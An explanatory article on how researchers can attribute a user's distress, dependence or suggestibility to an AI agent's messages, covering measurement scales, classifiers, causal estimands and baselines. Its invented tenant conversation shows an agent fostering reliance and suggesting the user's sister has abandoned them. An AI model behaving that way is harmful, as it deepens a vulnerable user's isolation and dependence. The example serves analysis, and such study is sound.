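# Did the AI agent cause it? Attributing a user's distress, dependence or suggestibility to earlier moves in a conversation

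## What has to be told apart, and how a user's state is measured

Conversational AI agents are systems such as ChatGPT that exchange messages with a user in ordinary language. Some users are in a vulnerable state after these exchanges, meaning that they are distressed, dependent on the agent, or unusually ready to accept what it tells them. Attribution means finding out how much of that state the agent's earlier messages caused and how much would have been present anyway. The question is gravest in the lawsuits that followed the deaths of young users, but it also matters for ordinary decisions about how an agent should talk.

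In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed a census-representative sample of 2,028 UK adults. They found that 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so every day. Attribution is hard because people in trouble seek out these conversations and developers build agents to respond to signs of trouble. The agent's sympathy and the user's distress therefore appear together in transcripts, whichever came first.

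In an invented conversation of twelve messages, a tenant asks an agent to draft a letter ending a lease, "now that it's just me here". The agent writes the letter and asks how the tenant is coping with the move. The tenant says they are fine, if a bit tired, and asks to change the date to the 30th. The agent corrects the date, remarks that moving alone is a lot to carry, and asks who is helping. The tenant says nobody much is, and that they have a sister, but she lives far away and hasn't rung for weeks. The agent praises the tenant's strength and asks when they last talked to anyone about all this. In the seventh message, the tenant writes that they have slept badly since a partner left in the spring. The agent sympathises and adds that the tenant can write at any hour. Forty minutes later, the tenant writes that this is easier than talking to people, who get tired of you. The agent replies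 that a sister who stops ringing has often pulled away for good. "You're probably right about her," the tenant writes in the eleventh message. "I've got nobody else, just you." In the last message, the agent promises to be there.

Each of the agent's six messages is a move. We can describe a move by whether it probes, flatters, reassures or, like the remark about the sister, alarms the user.

### Rival explanations of the same ending

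The simplest explanation is that the agent caused the tenant's state. On this account, the tenant was tired but contented when writing the first message, and the agent's questions, sympathy and remark about the sister changed that. This implies that the same tenant would have ended the chat in reasonable spirits if the agent had only drafted the letter. A claim about what would have happened to the same user had the agent acted differently is a counterfactual, and every rival explanation implies its own.

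The tenant's loneliness may have been visible from the start, since "Now that it's just me here" is an odd thing to put in a request for a letter. If they were already lonely when they typed it, a curt agent would have left them just as lonely. Or they may have been lonely but kept quiet about it until the agent had gained some trust. Disclosure means that a user reveals a state that already existed, as opposed to one that arose during the conversation. The bad sleep appears to be a disclosure because the tenant dates it to the spring, but "I've got nobody else" doesn't indicate when the feeling began.

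Moods also change on their own. The tenant may have been heading for a low night whatever the agent wrote, in which case the plain agent's user would have felt just as low an hour later. Something outside the conversation may also have caused the change. The tenant could have received an email from the landlord in those forty minutes, or seen a photograph of the former partner with someone new. The log has a gap in the timestamps but no record of what happened during it.

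Finally, the agent may have amplified something small. Here the plain agent's user ends the evening a little lonely and the actual tenant ends it very lonely, so the explanation has to include both the agent and the tenant's history. People's own accounts of harm tend to combine the two in this way. *From Lived Experience to Insight* (Chandra, Naik and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 283 people with experience of mental health problems about occasions when an AI agent had affected them badly, and sorted 290 such occasions into 19 kinds of agent behaviour, 21 psychological impacts and 15 user contexts. The scheme allows for both the agent and the user in every case. However, the link between them is based on the participant's own judgement, and the survey included only people who already reported a harm.

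Careful reading of transcripts will not settle whether the real agent produced the tenant's loneliness or merely drew it out, even if someone could rerun the evening with the plain agent. Suppose the plain agent drafts the letter and the tenant says thanks and leaves. The transcript would show no loneliness in either case, because the tenant either was not lonely or was lonely but was not asked about it.

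### Regression to the mean

People often start a conversation about their troubles when the troubles are at their worst, so they will probably feel better later whether or not the agent helps. This is called regression to the mean. An extreme rating reflects partly a lasting trait and partly a bad day, and the next day is usually less bad. Suppose users rate their distress from 0 to 10, the ratings have a mean of 3 and the same spread every day, and ratings a day apart correlate at 0.5. Users who start at 8 will then average 3 + 0.5 × (8 − 3) = 5.5 the next day, even if the agent has no effect. An agent they consulted in between would appear to have reduced their distress by 2.5 points. If the agent had actually increased their distress by one point, it would still appear to have reduced it by 1.5.

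Selecting users by their final state reverses the illusion. An investigator who picks users because their last distress rating was 8 will find that the same people averaged 5.5 the day before. Their distress seems to have risen by 2.5 points, but the rise comes entirely from how the investigator chose the cases. Complaints, court cases and most newspaper stories are selected in the same way before they reach an investigator.

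*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that followed 981 people through four weeks of chatbot use. Participants' scores at the start strongly predicted their scores at the end, and the authors raise the possibility of regression to the mean. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so a change common to all participants could be seasonal.

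### Confounders and randomisation

A confounder influences both the agent's moves and the user's later state, which can make the moves appear to cause the state. The break-up in the spring is an example. It leads the tenant to mention being tired, which draws sympathy from the agent, and it also leaves the tenant lonely by the end of the evening. Across thousands of such transcripts, sympathetic moves will correlate with loneliness at the end even if sympathy harms nobody. An analyst can adjust for a recorded confounder, but chat logs seldom record a break-up unless the user mentions it, and whether the user does so depends partly on the agent.

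Randomisation avoids the problem by using a coin toss to decide which tenants get the probing agent and which get the plain one. Because the toss is unrelated to anyone's break-up, the two groups will, apart from chance differences, contain similar numbers of recently separated people and be alike in everything else, recorded or not. A later difference between the groups' average states can then be attributed to the agent, but it doesn't show how a particular tenant would have responded to the other agent.

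Two studies of voice and text show how much users' choice of mode can distort a comparison. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, ran automatic detectors of emotional cues over 398,707 ChatGPT conversations. Most detectors fired between three and ten times as often in voice conversations, which users had chosen themselves, as in text. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, which assigned the mode at random, people disclosed more in text than in voice. The comparison is loose because emotional cues and disclosure are not quite the same, but we would expect this kind of reversal if people who want to talk about something troubling them prefer to speak.

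### Distress, dependence and suggestibility

The tenant's last message shows signs of distress, dependence and suggestibility at once, which is a reason to distinguish them. A user can be distressed but independent, or attached to an agent and happy about it.

Distress is a painful state of mind such as low mood, worry or felt loneliness. Psychologists usually measure it with short, standard self-report questionnaires. The PHQ-GAD-4 has four items on how often over the past two weeks a person has felt nervous, been unable to stop worrying, taken little interest in things or felt down. The WHO-5 measures positive feelings, with five statements about being cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in daily life. The UCLA-8 loneliness scale includes an item on whether the person has anyone to turn to, which is nearly what the tenant says unprompted. The Lubben-6 counts the relatives and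 friends whom the person hears from, can confide in or could call on for help. Kirk and colleagues gave participants all four questionnaires before and after a month of conversations. The answers overlapped so much that the researchers reduced the 23 items to two scores, one for emotional health and one for social health.

These instruments suit trials that last weeks. Some of them are close to useless for a single conversation, because a question about the past fortnight has nearly the same true answer at the first message as at the twelfth. If the tenant's PHQ-GAD-4 score did jump within the hour, the conversation would most likely have changed how the tenant looked back on the fortnight. That might be worth knowing, but it is different from a change in symptoms. Studies of a single conversation need a question about the present moment. Kirk and colleagues used an affect grid, a square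 on which people mark how pleasant and how aroused they feel, immediately before and after each emotional conversation.

Dependence means that the user has come to need the agent. They turn to it for things they would once have managed alone or with other people, and they find it hard to stop. Researchers disagree about what to ask. Kirk and colleagues adapted items from research on human relationships, including "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week" and statements about wanting to talk over problems between sessions and acting on the AI's advice. They call agreement with the first item separation distress, but it is a sign of attachment and can be high in someone whose mood is otherwise good. Fang and colleagues used separate scales for emotional dependence and problematic use of ChatGPT. They first measured dependence after a week of use, since people can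 hardly report dependence on something they have not tried. Their starting level therefore includes any dependence that formed in that first week.

Users may mean something else by "dependence". In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 290 people aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. Seventy-four agreed that they were dependent, but they did not score as dependent on existing scales. Respondents described constant use, efficiency and handing over tasks. When asked on a five-point scale whether they used AI to manage their feelings, the dependent group gave a median answer of 2, against 1 for everyone else. A scale built around emotional need would miss most of this, and a question about handing over tasks would probably miss a case like the tenant's.

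A strong bond with an AI is also not a harm in itself. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) presents a questionnaire with subscales for emotional realism, separation anxiety, emotional investment and romantic intimacy. Total scores had a correlation of 0.53 with how much people felt that AI helped them flourish. The data come from a single point in time, so the correlation could mean that bonding does people good, or that people who feel well served grow attached. In either case, a high score alone is weak evidence of harm.

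Behaviour can be used to check self-report. The tenant could come back the next evening, keep writing after the letter is finished, or decline to ring the sister. Each has an innocent explanation, since people also return to tools that work. A sharper test is whether people will spend extra time to stay. At the end of their study, Kirk and colleagues let participants choose between simply leaving and taking the time to say goodbye to the AI. Those who said goodbye had averaged 65.6 out of 100 on separation distress, against 35.9 for those who simply left. That gap suggests the choice reflects attachment, though some participants were surely just being polite, as people also say please and thank you to machines.

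Suggestibility is a readiness to accept the agent's claims without good grounds. Self-report is a weak measure of it, because people who have absorbed a suggestion do not experience it as one. Forensic psychologists, who are concerned with suggestible witnesses, test behaviour instead. In the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale, an examiner reads out a short story and then asks twenty questions about it, fifteen of them misleading. The examiner then tells the person that they have made mistakes, regardless of their answers, and repeats the questions. One score counts how often the person went along with a misleading question, and another counts how many answers they changed after being told they had made mistakes.

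The equivalent in a chat is a planted false detail. The agent might refer to "the £300 deposit you mentioned" when the tenant mentioned no sum, and the investigator would look for the £300 in the tenant's later messages. The investigator knows this detail is false, but can't be sure the remark about the sister was. The tenant may have had good reasons outside the transcript for thinking that the sister had drifted away, and agreeing with a plausible guess is not suggestibility. However, a user may let a planted error pass out of politeness or because it doesn't matter. A single test late in the conversation also can't show whether suggestibility has changed, so an investigator who wants to know whether the agent increased it needs a comparable test near the beginning. And planting falsehoods in the chat of a person who may be in distress is hard to justify outside a study the person has consented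 to.

### What a text classifier reads

In most real conversations, the user hasn't filled in a questionnaire, so investigators rely on the text. Since nobody can read millions of chats, they use a classifier, a program that assigns labels to text. Phang and colleagues built theirs from language models with written instructions. Five broad classifiers check a whole conversation for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and potential dependence. If a relevant one flags the conversation, narrower classifiers look for particular cues. Twelve examine the user's messages, six examine the agent's (for pet names or personal questions, for example) and two examine pairs of messages.

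The message-by-message version marks a whole conversation if it flags any one message. Phang and colleagues point out that this biases long conversations towards false positives, and they adjust for it in an appendix. If a detector wrongly flags each message with an independent probability of 2%, it will mark 11% of conversations with six user messages and 70% of those with sixty. Without a correction, people who talk to an agent at length will look more troubled than people who don't, even when the two groups are otherwise alike. Phang and colleagues treat their results as descriptive statistics about patterns of use and do not claim precision about single conversations.

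Distress in text can also be graded. In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) used a four-step scale: no distress; mild distress, with negative feelings but some coping or humour; moderate distress that interferes with daily functioning, for instance through insomnia; and moderate distress with thoughts of harming oneself or others. They instructed a language model to write as users at each step, and two raters with clinical training labelled a sample of the messages. Agreement with the intended step was 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. So trained readers can identify the level of distress a text displays. Simulated users cannot show whether that level matches what a person feels, because the instructions set only what the text displays.

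On this scale, the tenant's third message, "a bit tired", shows no distress, or mild distress at most. The seventh, "I have slept badly since the spring", reports insomnia, which counts as moderate. The rating therefore rises between the two messages, even though the insomnia began months earlier.

### Growing disclosure looks like growing distress

Scales of disclosure and scales of distress overlap at their highest levels. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) grades what users reveal in four levels: public facts, personal preferences, matters of personal meaning, and emotional vulnerability. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation* summarises an account of relationships in which people move from peripheral information towards the core of the self, and the deepest layer is the disclosure of strong emotions, particularly negative ones such as fear or distress. The vulnerability detector of Phang and colleagues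 flags openness about struggles or sensitive emotions, which is essentially disclosure. A user who is only opening up will therefore score higher on a distress scale, and the rise will follow the agent's friendliest moves.

There is good evidence that agents can make people open up. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, people with warmer, relationship-seeking agents reported about 2.5 points more comfort in sharing personal thoughts, on a 100-point scale, than people with colder ones. The average was already 68, and comfort is different from what people reveal. *Dialoging Resonance (2021)* examined users' replies and found that the more deeply a chatbot disclosed things about itself, the more deeply users disclosed in return, more so when discussing COVID-19 than films. Personal questions can also make people open up. PsyPost's *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms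 that help humans bond with AI* describes an experiment in which a chatbot asked either small-talk questions or deep personal ones, and people readily shared personal details when it asked the deep ones. The tenant's agent asked three such questions before the seventh message.

In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) had 492 students spend fifteen minutes exchanging increasingly personal questions and answers with a partner whose replies the researchers had prepared in advance. Feelings of closeness grew in that time even when participants believed their partner was an AI, but labelling the partner as an AI rather than a human reduced that growth and shortened participants' answers. The researchers measured disclosure by counting words about the self, emotions and social life, many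 of which a crude word-based measure of distress would also count.

The evidence on changes over months is less consistent. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) studied the donated ChatGPT histories of 300 people, from January 2023 to October 2025, and found that personal disclosure became more common and more varied. But the share of ChatGPT's messages with human-like self-presentation also rose, from about 30% to about 60%, mostly after mid-2024, so it is hard to tell whether users disclosed more because their trust grew or because ChatGPT presented itself as more human. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports a two-wave survey with 439 people in the second wave. Heavier use at the start predicted more disclosure later, but disclosure at the start did not significantly predict heavier use. This fits the idea that people disclose more as they become familiar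 with the agent, although a third factor, such as a worsening home life, could drive both.

Some findings go the other way. *A Longitudinal Study of Self-Disclosure in Human–Chatbot Relationships (2023)* followed 28 people for twelve weeks and found that the range of topics could shrink as the relationship matured, while depth developed in at least four different ways. In *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions (2025)*, people whose first conversation was the emotional one felt more comfortable disclosing to a chatbot that presented itself as a stranger than to one that presented itself as a familiar companion. An investigator therefore cannot assume that a late confession had to wait for trust, or that a user who was silent early on had nothing to confess.

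What people write can also change without a matching change in their measured inner state. *Alter egos alter engagement* describes an experiment in which an instruction to take another perspective led people to write more, and more deeply, to a wellbeing chatbot than a control group did. Their readiness to change, measured by questionnaire, improved no faster than the control group's. A measure based on the text alone would have shown a difference between the groups.

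Suppose a trial randomly assigns tenants to a warm or a cold agent and scores their messages for distress. Randomisation makes the two groups alike at the outset, but warmth then leads one group to disclose more, so its messages will look more distressed even if both groups feel the same. The trial can show how warmth affects what tenants write, but to learn what they feel, the investigator has to ask them, preferably in the same words for both groups and on a separate page that the agent cannot see.

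Asking about a user's state can change it. A pop-up after the fourth message that asks "How lonely do you feel right now?" may set the tenant thinking about loneliness, or may bring some relief by giving the feeling a name. It may also reveal the purpose of the study. The agent's own question about when the tenant last talked to anyone likewise measures the tenant's state and may change it. If every participant answers the same questions, comparisons between groups remain mostly valid, unless the questions affect people differently depending on which agent they have. The Solomon four-group design, a standard remedy in psychology, tests for this. It randomises the agent and, separately, whether participants answer any questions beforehand, so that the investigator can estimate the effect of the questions. The design requires a larger trial and leaves half the participants without a starting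 score.

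## Defining the effect: which move, compared with what

A good questionnaire can measure how lonely the tenant was at the end of the evening. An investigator who wants to work out how much of that loneliness the agent caused must also specify which part of the agent's behaviour is in question and what would have taken its place. Everyone in the treatment group of a drug trial takes the same pill, but a conversation has no fixed content because the user writes half of it.

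Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, illustrate the problem with an imaginary experiment in which people are randomly assigned a civil or an uncivil chatbot and then asked what they think of democratic institutions. A 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll are both assigned the uncivil chatbot. The therapist calms the exchange, and it stays fairly polite. The troll opens with an insult, and the exchange gets steadily nastier. Despite the same assignment, their conversations differed because of who they were, which probably also affects what they think of democracy.

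The tenant's chat works the same way. A tenant with plenty of friends might answer the agent's first question with "fine, my brother's got a van", which would give the agent little to sympathise with. This tenant's answer, "nobody much", invites another question. The user's traits shape each reply, and each reply shapes the agent's next message. By the tenth message, the agent's remark about the sister is partly the tenant's doing, since the agent could hardly have made it if the tenant hadn't mentioned her.

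### Notation for a conversation

Fresh and Shin number the turns of a conversation with *t*, writing Rₜ for the user's message and Aₜ for the agent's. In their main version the agent speaks first, but the scheme also fits chats like the tenant's, where the user does. In the tenant's chat, R₀ is the request for a letter, and A₀ is the letter and the question about the move. The remark about the sister is A₄, and "I've got nobody else, just you" comes in R₅.

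The history Hₜ is everything that came before the agent's message Aₜ:

Hₜ = (R₀, A₀, R₁, A₁, …, Rₜ)

H₄ is the first nine messages of the tenant's chat, and C is the complete conversation of twelve messages. U is the user's own characteristics, such as temperament or number of friends, many of which nobody has recorded. Z is whatever the investigator assigns, for instance a warm or a plain agent. Y is the outcome after the conversation, here loneliness on a scale from 0 to 10.

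The agent's policy, π, is the rule by which it chooses each message based on the conversation so far. The policy covers the developer's standing instructions, the effects of training, and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. Most agents choose partly at random, which is written Aₜ ~ πₜ(· | Hₜ), meaning that the agent draws its message Aₜ with probabilities that depend on the history Hₜ. The same tenant could therefore have had a different conversation that evening with the same agent.

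Brackets after Y mark a counterfactual. Y(H₄, a) is how lonely the tenant would be if the first nine messages had gone as they did and the agent had then sent message *a*. Y(H₄, a′) is how lonely the tenant would be if the agent had instead sent a different message, a′. An effect is the difference between two such values. Researchers can observe only one of them for each tenant, so studies estimate an average over many users, written E[…].

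### Several questions inside one

"Did the agent cause it?" could mean any of the following, which Fresh and Shin define separately.

| Quantity | Definition | The question for tenants |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment effect | E[Y(z) − Y(z′)] | Do tenants end up lonelier if a trial puts them in the warm agent's group? |
| Opening message effect | E[Y(a₀) − Y(a₀′)] | What if the agent had sent the letter without asking about the move? |
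| Policy effect | E[Y(π) − Y(π′)] | What if the developer replaced this agent with one that keeps to the letter? |
| Message effect | E[Y(Hₜ, a) − Y(Hₜ, a′)] | After the same nine messages, what difference did the remark about the sister make? |
| Feature effect | E[Y(d) − Y(d′)] | Does a warmer conversation leave tenants lonelier than a cooler one? |
| Exposure effect | E[Y(e) − Y(e′)] | Do three probing questions do more than one? |

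The message effect and the policy effect can differ for the same evening. Suppose the agent's early sympathy lowers a tenant's loneliness by two points and the remark about the sister raises it by two. The message effect of the remark is +2, but the policy effect, compared with an agent that only drafts letters, is zero. A developer who looked only at the policy effect would leave the remark in place, and a lawyer who looked only at the remark would overstate the agent's overall effect on the tenant's loneliness.

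The assignment effect, which statisticians call an intention-to-treat effect, is the easiest to estimate because a coin toss determines Z. It covers everything that comes with the assignment, including the agent's opening message and the rule it follows afterwards. The average includes everyone in the group, even a tenant who takes the letter from the warm agent and leaves at once, having had almost no warm conversation. Because it measures the effect of offering people the warm agent, it is a poor guide to the effect of warmth itself.

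A policy effect also requires the policy to stay the same for everyone in the study. If the developer updates the agent halfway through, or the agent carries over what it learned from earlier users, later participants get a different policy under the same name. Even when the policy stays the same, its effect is an average over people whose experiences differ widely. Two agents could produce the same average loneliness, one by leaving everyone slightly lonely and the other by leaving most people not lonely and a few severely lonely.

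The agent's opening message, A₀, is a simpler target when the agent speaks first, because an investigator can randomise the greeting before the user has had any influence. If the user writes first, as the tenant did, A₀ is already a reply and raises the same difficulties as any later message. The agent was replying to "now that it's just me here", and a user who had left those words out might never have been asked about the move.

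Exposure is a running total of some feature over the conversation. The tenant's agent asked three probing questions in six messages, so an analyst could record the exposure as a count of three or a share of one half. The count depends heavily on how long the user stays. If lonely people keep writing, they will be asked more probing questions than people who leave after the letter, and loneliness will rise with exposure even if the questions are harmless. The share does not automatically grow with length, but it treats one question in two messages as equal to thirty in sixty, so it is a poor fit for something that is supposed to build up. The effect also need not rise steadily with exposure. Fresh and Shin give the example of empathy that builds trust up to a point and then begins to seem forced.

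They also define the effect of one whole conversation compared with another, E[Y(c) − Y(c′)]. This is probably what most people mean when they blame a conversation for what followed. But an investigator can only assign a complete conversation by scripting the user's side of it, and then the user is no longer really having the conversation.

### What it takes to identify a message effect

The tenant's case depends mainly on message effects. An effect is identified if enough data of the available kind would reveal its true value. Fresh and Shin set out three conditions for identifying a message effect, and each is hard to meet with an ordinary chat log.

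Sequential ignorability requires that, among users with the same history, the agent's next message is as good as random:

Aₜ ⊥ Y(Hₜ, a) | Hₜ

The symbol ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and the vertical bar means "given". The formula means that once we know the first nine messages, also knowing whether a tenant received the remark about the sister does not help us predict how lonely that tenant would have been after any given reply. Fresh and Shin expect this condition to fail, because traits that the history does not capture influence both the messages and the outcome.

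Their argument needs a qualification for an AI agent. The agent has no access to the tenant's temperament except through its input. If the same policy receives identical input in two conversations, its next messages can differ only by chance, and the condition holds. But logs seldom contain everything the agent received. They may omit notes from earlier chats, a photograph, or instructions the user wrote months ago. Users also choose between models and personas, and a lonely user may choose a warmer one. Many services let users ask for a different answer to the same message. If the log keeps only the answer they accepted, they have helped select it.

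A more basic problem is that identical histories hardly ever occur. Suppose an analyst sorts messages using a crude scheme with just four types. The nine messages before the remark about the sister can then form 4⁹ = 262,144 different sequences, so a million conversations would supply about four per sequence on average. The analyst therefore has to summarize each history and compare those that are similar in some respect, such as topic or emotional tone. Fresh and Shin write the summary as Sₜ = φ(Hₜ), where φ is whatever rule turns the full history into the summary. A user's trait can then affect the history in a way that the agent reacts to but the summary omits.

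For example, suppose that in a group of conversations with the same summary, half the tenants were already lonely and will score 7 at the end whatever the agent writes, while the other half will score 3. The remark about the sister has no effect on anyone. But the lonely tenants have written about their sisters more bleakly, so the agent makes the remark to 80% of them and to only 20% of the rest. Tenants who received the remark average 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 3 = 6.2, and those who didn't average 0.2 × 7 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.8, so the remark appears to add 2.4 points of loneliness.

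Fresh and Shin derive the general formula for this error. For histories *h* it is

Bias(h) = (E[Y(h, a) | A = a, H = h] − E[Y(h, a) | H = h]) − (E[Y(h, a′) | A = a′, H = h] − E[Y(h, a′) | H = h])

The first bracket is the difference between the people who received message *a* and the whole group in the outcome they would have after *a*. The second is the same difference for *a′*. When summaries replace full histories, the example gives (6.2 − 5) − (3.8 − 5) = 2.4, which is the entire apparent effect.

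Consistency requires that, when the agent sends message *a*, the outcome we observe is the Y(Hₜ, a) that we set out to study. This is nearly a truism when *a* is an exact string of words, but analysts of logs usually study a type of message. "A sister who stops ringing has often pulled away for good" and "You should see a doctor about that sleep" might both carry the label "alarms". No single outcome follows an alarming message, so its effect is not well defined until the analyst specifies which message is meant. Even the same words can amount to different treatments. In an example from Fresh and Shin, a chatbot tells two people that it understands their concern about democratic institutions. This sounds sincere after a long respectful exchange and patronising after a string of dismissive replies. An analyst whose summary of the history leaves out the earlier tone would treat the two as one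 message.

Positivity requires that the agent had some chance of sending either message after the history in question: Pr(Aₜ = a | Hₜ) > 0. Developers train agents to avoid bad replies, which can make this condition fail. A well-trained agent will almost never answer "I have slept badly since my partner left" with a brisk remark about the notice period, so its logs can't be used to estimate what happens to tenants who get that reply. An agent set to reply without randomness always sends the same message after the same history, so positivity fails everywhere. More data doesn't help. The analyst has to change the agent or ask about replies it does sometimes give.

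A log also doesn't record the outcome. Researchers have to infer Y from what the user writes next, where disclosure and distress are easily confused, and some users write nothing. If the tenant closes the app in tears after the remark about the sister, there is no eleventh message to infer it from. Experiments that randomise single messages can secure ignorability and positivity at the turns where they intervene, but they still have to measure the outcome outside the chat.

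A measured message effect applies to a particular context within a conversation. Suppose an alarming remark about a relative raises loneliness by two points among users who have already said they are lonely, and has no effect on anyone else. The average effect is then 0.2 points on a service where users have already said this in 10% of conversations, and 1.2 points on a companion app where they have done so in 60%. Fresh and Shin define both the effect within one type of context and the average over contexts as they occur in the data, and a reader needs to know which one a study reports.

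### Feature bundling

Most people who ask about the agent's influence are interested in qualities such as warmth, flattery or alarm, but a message with one of these qualities always has other features too. The tenant's agent sympathised about the bad sleep and, in the same message, offered to be available at any hour. If the tenant comes to depend on the agent, either the sympathy or the offer could be the cause. Warm messages also tend to be longer and more personal than plain ones, and they more often end with a question.

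Fresh and Shin use D for the feature of a message that an investigator measures and B for everything else about the message that affects the outcome. The difference in outcomes between users who receive warm messages and users who receive plain ones is the effect of warmth alone only if B is, on average, the same in both groups. Randomly assigning the messages does not ensure this, because it balances the users across the groups but does not change how the messages differ.

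The error can reverse the sign of the estimated effect. Suppose warmth lowers distress by 1 point and a personal question raises it by 1.5, because the question makes the user think about their troubles. If every warm message contains a personal question and no plain one does, warmth appears to raise distress by half a point. If half the plain messages also contain a personal question, warmth appears to lower distress by a quarter of a point, though its true effect is the same in both cases.

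Investigators can write pairs of messages that match in length and content and differ only in tone, which removes the other differences they have thought of. But matching may make the messages unrealistic, since perhaps no real agent would send a warm message without questions or personal remarks.

Another approach is to treat random assignment as a nudge towards the feature. Suppose a trial assigns tenants to a warm or a plain agent, and raters score the warmth of each conversation. If assignment to the warm agent raises the warmth score by 2 points and loneliness by 0.4, dividing 0.4 by 2 gives an estimated 0.2 points of added loneliness per point of warmth. Economists call this an instrumental-variable estimate. It applies only to people whose conversations became warmer because of the assignment, and Fresh and Shin explain why it is fragile. The assignment must affect loneliness only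 through warmth, but a warm agent probably also makes conversations longer. The assignment must also never make a conversation cooler than it would have been with the plain agent, but some tenants find a chummy letter-writing service off-putting and reply so curtly that this happens.

### The choice of baseline

Every quantity so far contains a primed symbol (z′, π′ or a′) for the baseline, the alternative that the agent's actual behaviour is compared with. The results depend on the baseline as much as on the behaviour. Suppose the tenant's loneliness is 6 at the end of the evening. It would have been 7 after an evening alone, 5 after a chat with the plain agent, and 4 after a long call with a friend. The agent then lowered the tenant's loneliness by one point compared with the evening alone, but raised it by one compared with the plain agent and by two compared with the call.

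Tappin's *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* argues that the choice of baseline can change the sign of an agent's effect as well as its size. In one of the loneliness experiments it discusses, participants spent fifteen minutes talking to the language model GPT-3, talking to an anonymous stranger online, watching YouTube, or sitting with their thoughts. Loneliness fell by about the same amount in both groups that talked, and did not fall significantly in the others. So the model helped compared with YouTube but made little difference compared with a stranger. Tappin points out that none of these experiments compared the model with time spent with friends or family, and that it might have looked harmful against that baseline.

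A comparison with "no conversation" therefore has to specify what the person would have done instead. The tenant might have rung the sister, or scrolled through photographs of the former partner. Studies that leave the alternative to the participant compare the agent with a mixture of such activities. The way a study withholds the agent matters too. The trial of Therabot, a chatbot that experts adapted for treating mental illness, found improvements in depression, anxiety and eating disorders over four weeks compared with people on a waiting list. Tappin notes that being on a waiting list may itself make symptoms worse, because it is stressful to know that help exists and that you aren't getting it. A waiting list is still the right comparison for people who would otherwise have waited months for a therapist.

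A neutral agent seems a cleaner comparison, since it holds the medium and the time spent constant, but it is hard to decide what counts as neutral. Tappin discusses a prominent study of sycophancy, the tendency of agents to flatter and agree with users. Participants who discussed a real quarrel with a sycophantic agent became more convinced that they were right than participants who discussed it with a non-sycophantic one. But in one of the experiments, the researchers had instructed the non-sycophantic agent to regard the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, so part of the difference may come from participants being told off. For the tenant, an agent that ignores the bad sleep and asks for the landlord's postcode isn't neutral either, because some people would find its businesslike manner soothing and others would feel snubbed.

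For a single message, the natural baseline is another reply by the same agent at the same point, but there are many to choose from. Instead of the remark about the sister, the agent could have written that it can't know why she stopped ringing, or it could have encouraged the tenant to ring her. The encouragement might do some good, which would make the actual remark look worse by comparison. An investigator can avoid hand-picking a reply by drawing several from the agent's own policy. But if the agent makes some version of the same remark in 95 draws out of 100, the baseline contains nearly the same harm as the message under study, and the measured effect will be close to zero. Drawing from the policy therefore shows whether the message was unusual for this agent, but the investigator needs a reply from another source to find out whether the agent's usual message does harm.

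Many worried relatives have a human confidant in mind as the comparison, but human confidants are hard to standardise. Fresh and Shin note that each person has their own manner, tires or learns from one conversation to the next, and says things whose meaning depends on who they are. Human confidants also flatter us. The sycophancy study found that chatbots affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, but those humans were mostly anonymous strangers on Reddit or advice columnists, and Tappin suspects that a spouse or close friend would be more inclined to take the user's side. In the tenant's case, a friend might well have been ruder about the sister than the agent was.

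Tappin argues that the correct baseline depends on what is being estimated, and that for the effects of chatbots on individuals and society, it is whatever people would otherwise have been doing. Finding that out takes separate research, such as time-use diaries or experiments in which people give up chatbots for a while. Records of online activity miss what people do offline, and people misremember how they spent their time. The alternatives also change as more people use agents. For example, friends may be less available to talk because they are using agents themselves.

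An agent can change the alternatives within a single relationship too. If the remark persuades the tenant to give up on the sister, then next month the realistic alternative to talking to the agent is being alone, and each later conversation may look helpful by comparison. An investigator who asks about the cumulative effect should set the baseline before the first move in question, when the tenant still had the sister to ring, because a later baseline would already include the harm.

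The question also arises in European law. Article 5(1)(a) of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques and thereby materially distort people's behaviour, whether or not that is the objective. The system must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause them to take "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken", in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. This wording can apply to giving up on the sister, but not to loneliness, which isn't a decision. Point (b), which covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a social or economic situation, doesn't mention what the person would otherwise have decided. Even so, it is hard to show that behaviour was distorted without some idea of what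 it would otherwise have been. The European Parliament and Council (2026) later amended Article 5 to add prohibitions concerning sexual images, but did not change the wording of point (a).

"Otherwise" could mean without any AI, with a different version of the same AI, or with other sources of information and company. Tappin found no answer in the Act or in the European Commission's guidelines on it, and in mid-2026 knew of no major enforcement case that might have provided one. *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, says that the guidelines are not binding and that Article 5 calls for each case to be assessed on its own facts. Recital 29 in the Act's preamble, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, warns against assuming an intention to distort behaviour when the distortion results from factors external to the AI system. The landlord's email might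 be such a factor. But the warning concerns intention, so it helps little when a system distorts behaviour unintentionally.

### Natural preference shifts

Researchers on recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos or posts people see, faced the baseline problem before conversational agents were common. People's tastes change anyway, so a designer who wants to know whether a recommender is changing them needs some idea of how they would have developed without it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) defines natural preference shifts as the changes that occur when a user receives random recommendations. The random recommender stands in for an ideal but unattainable baseline, in which the user could see and take in all the available content and choose freely from it.

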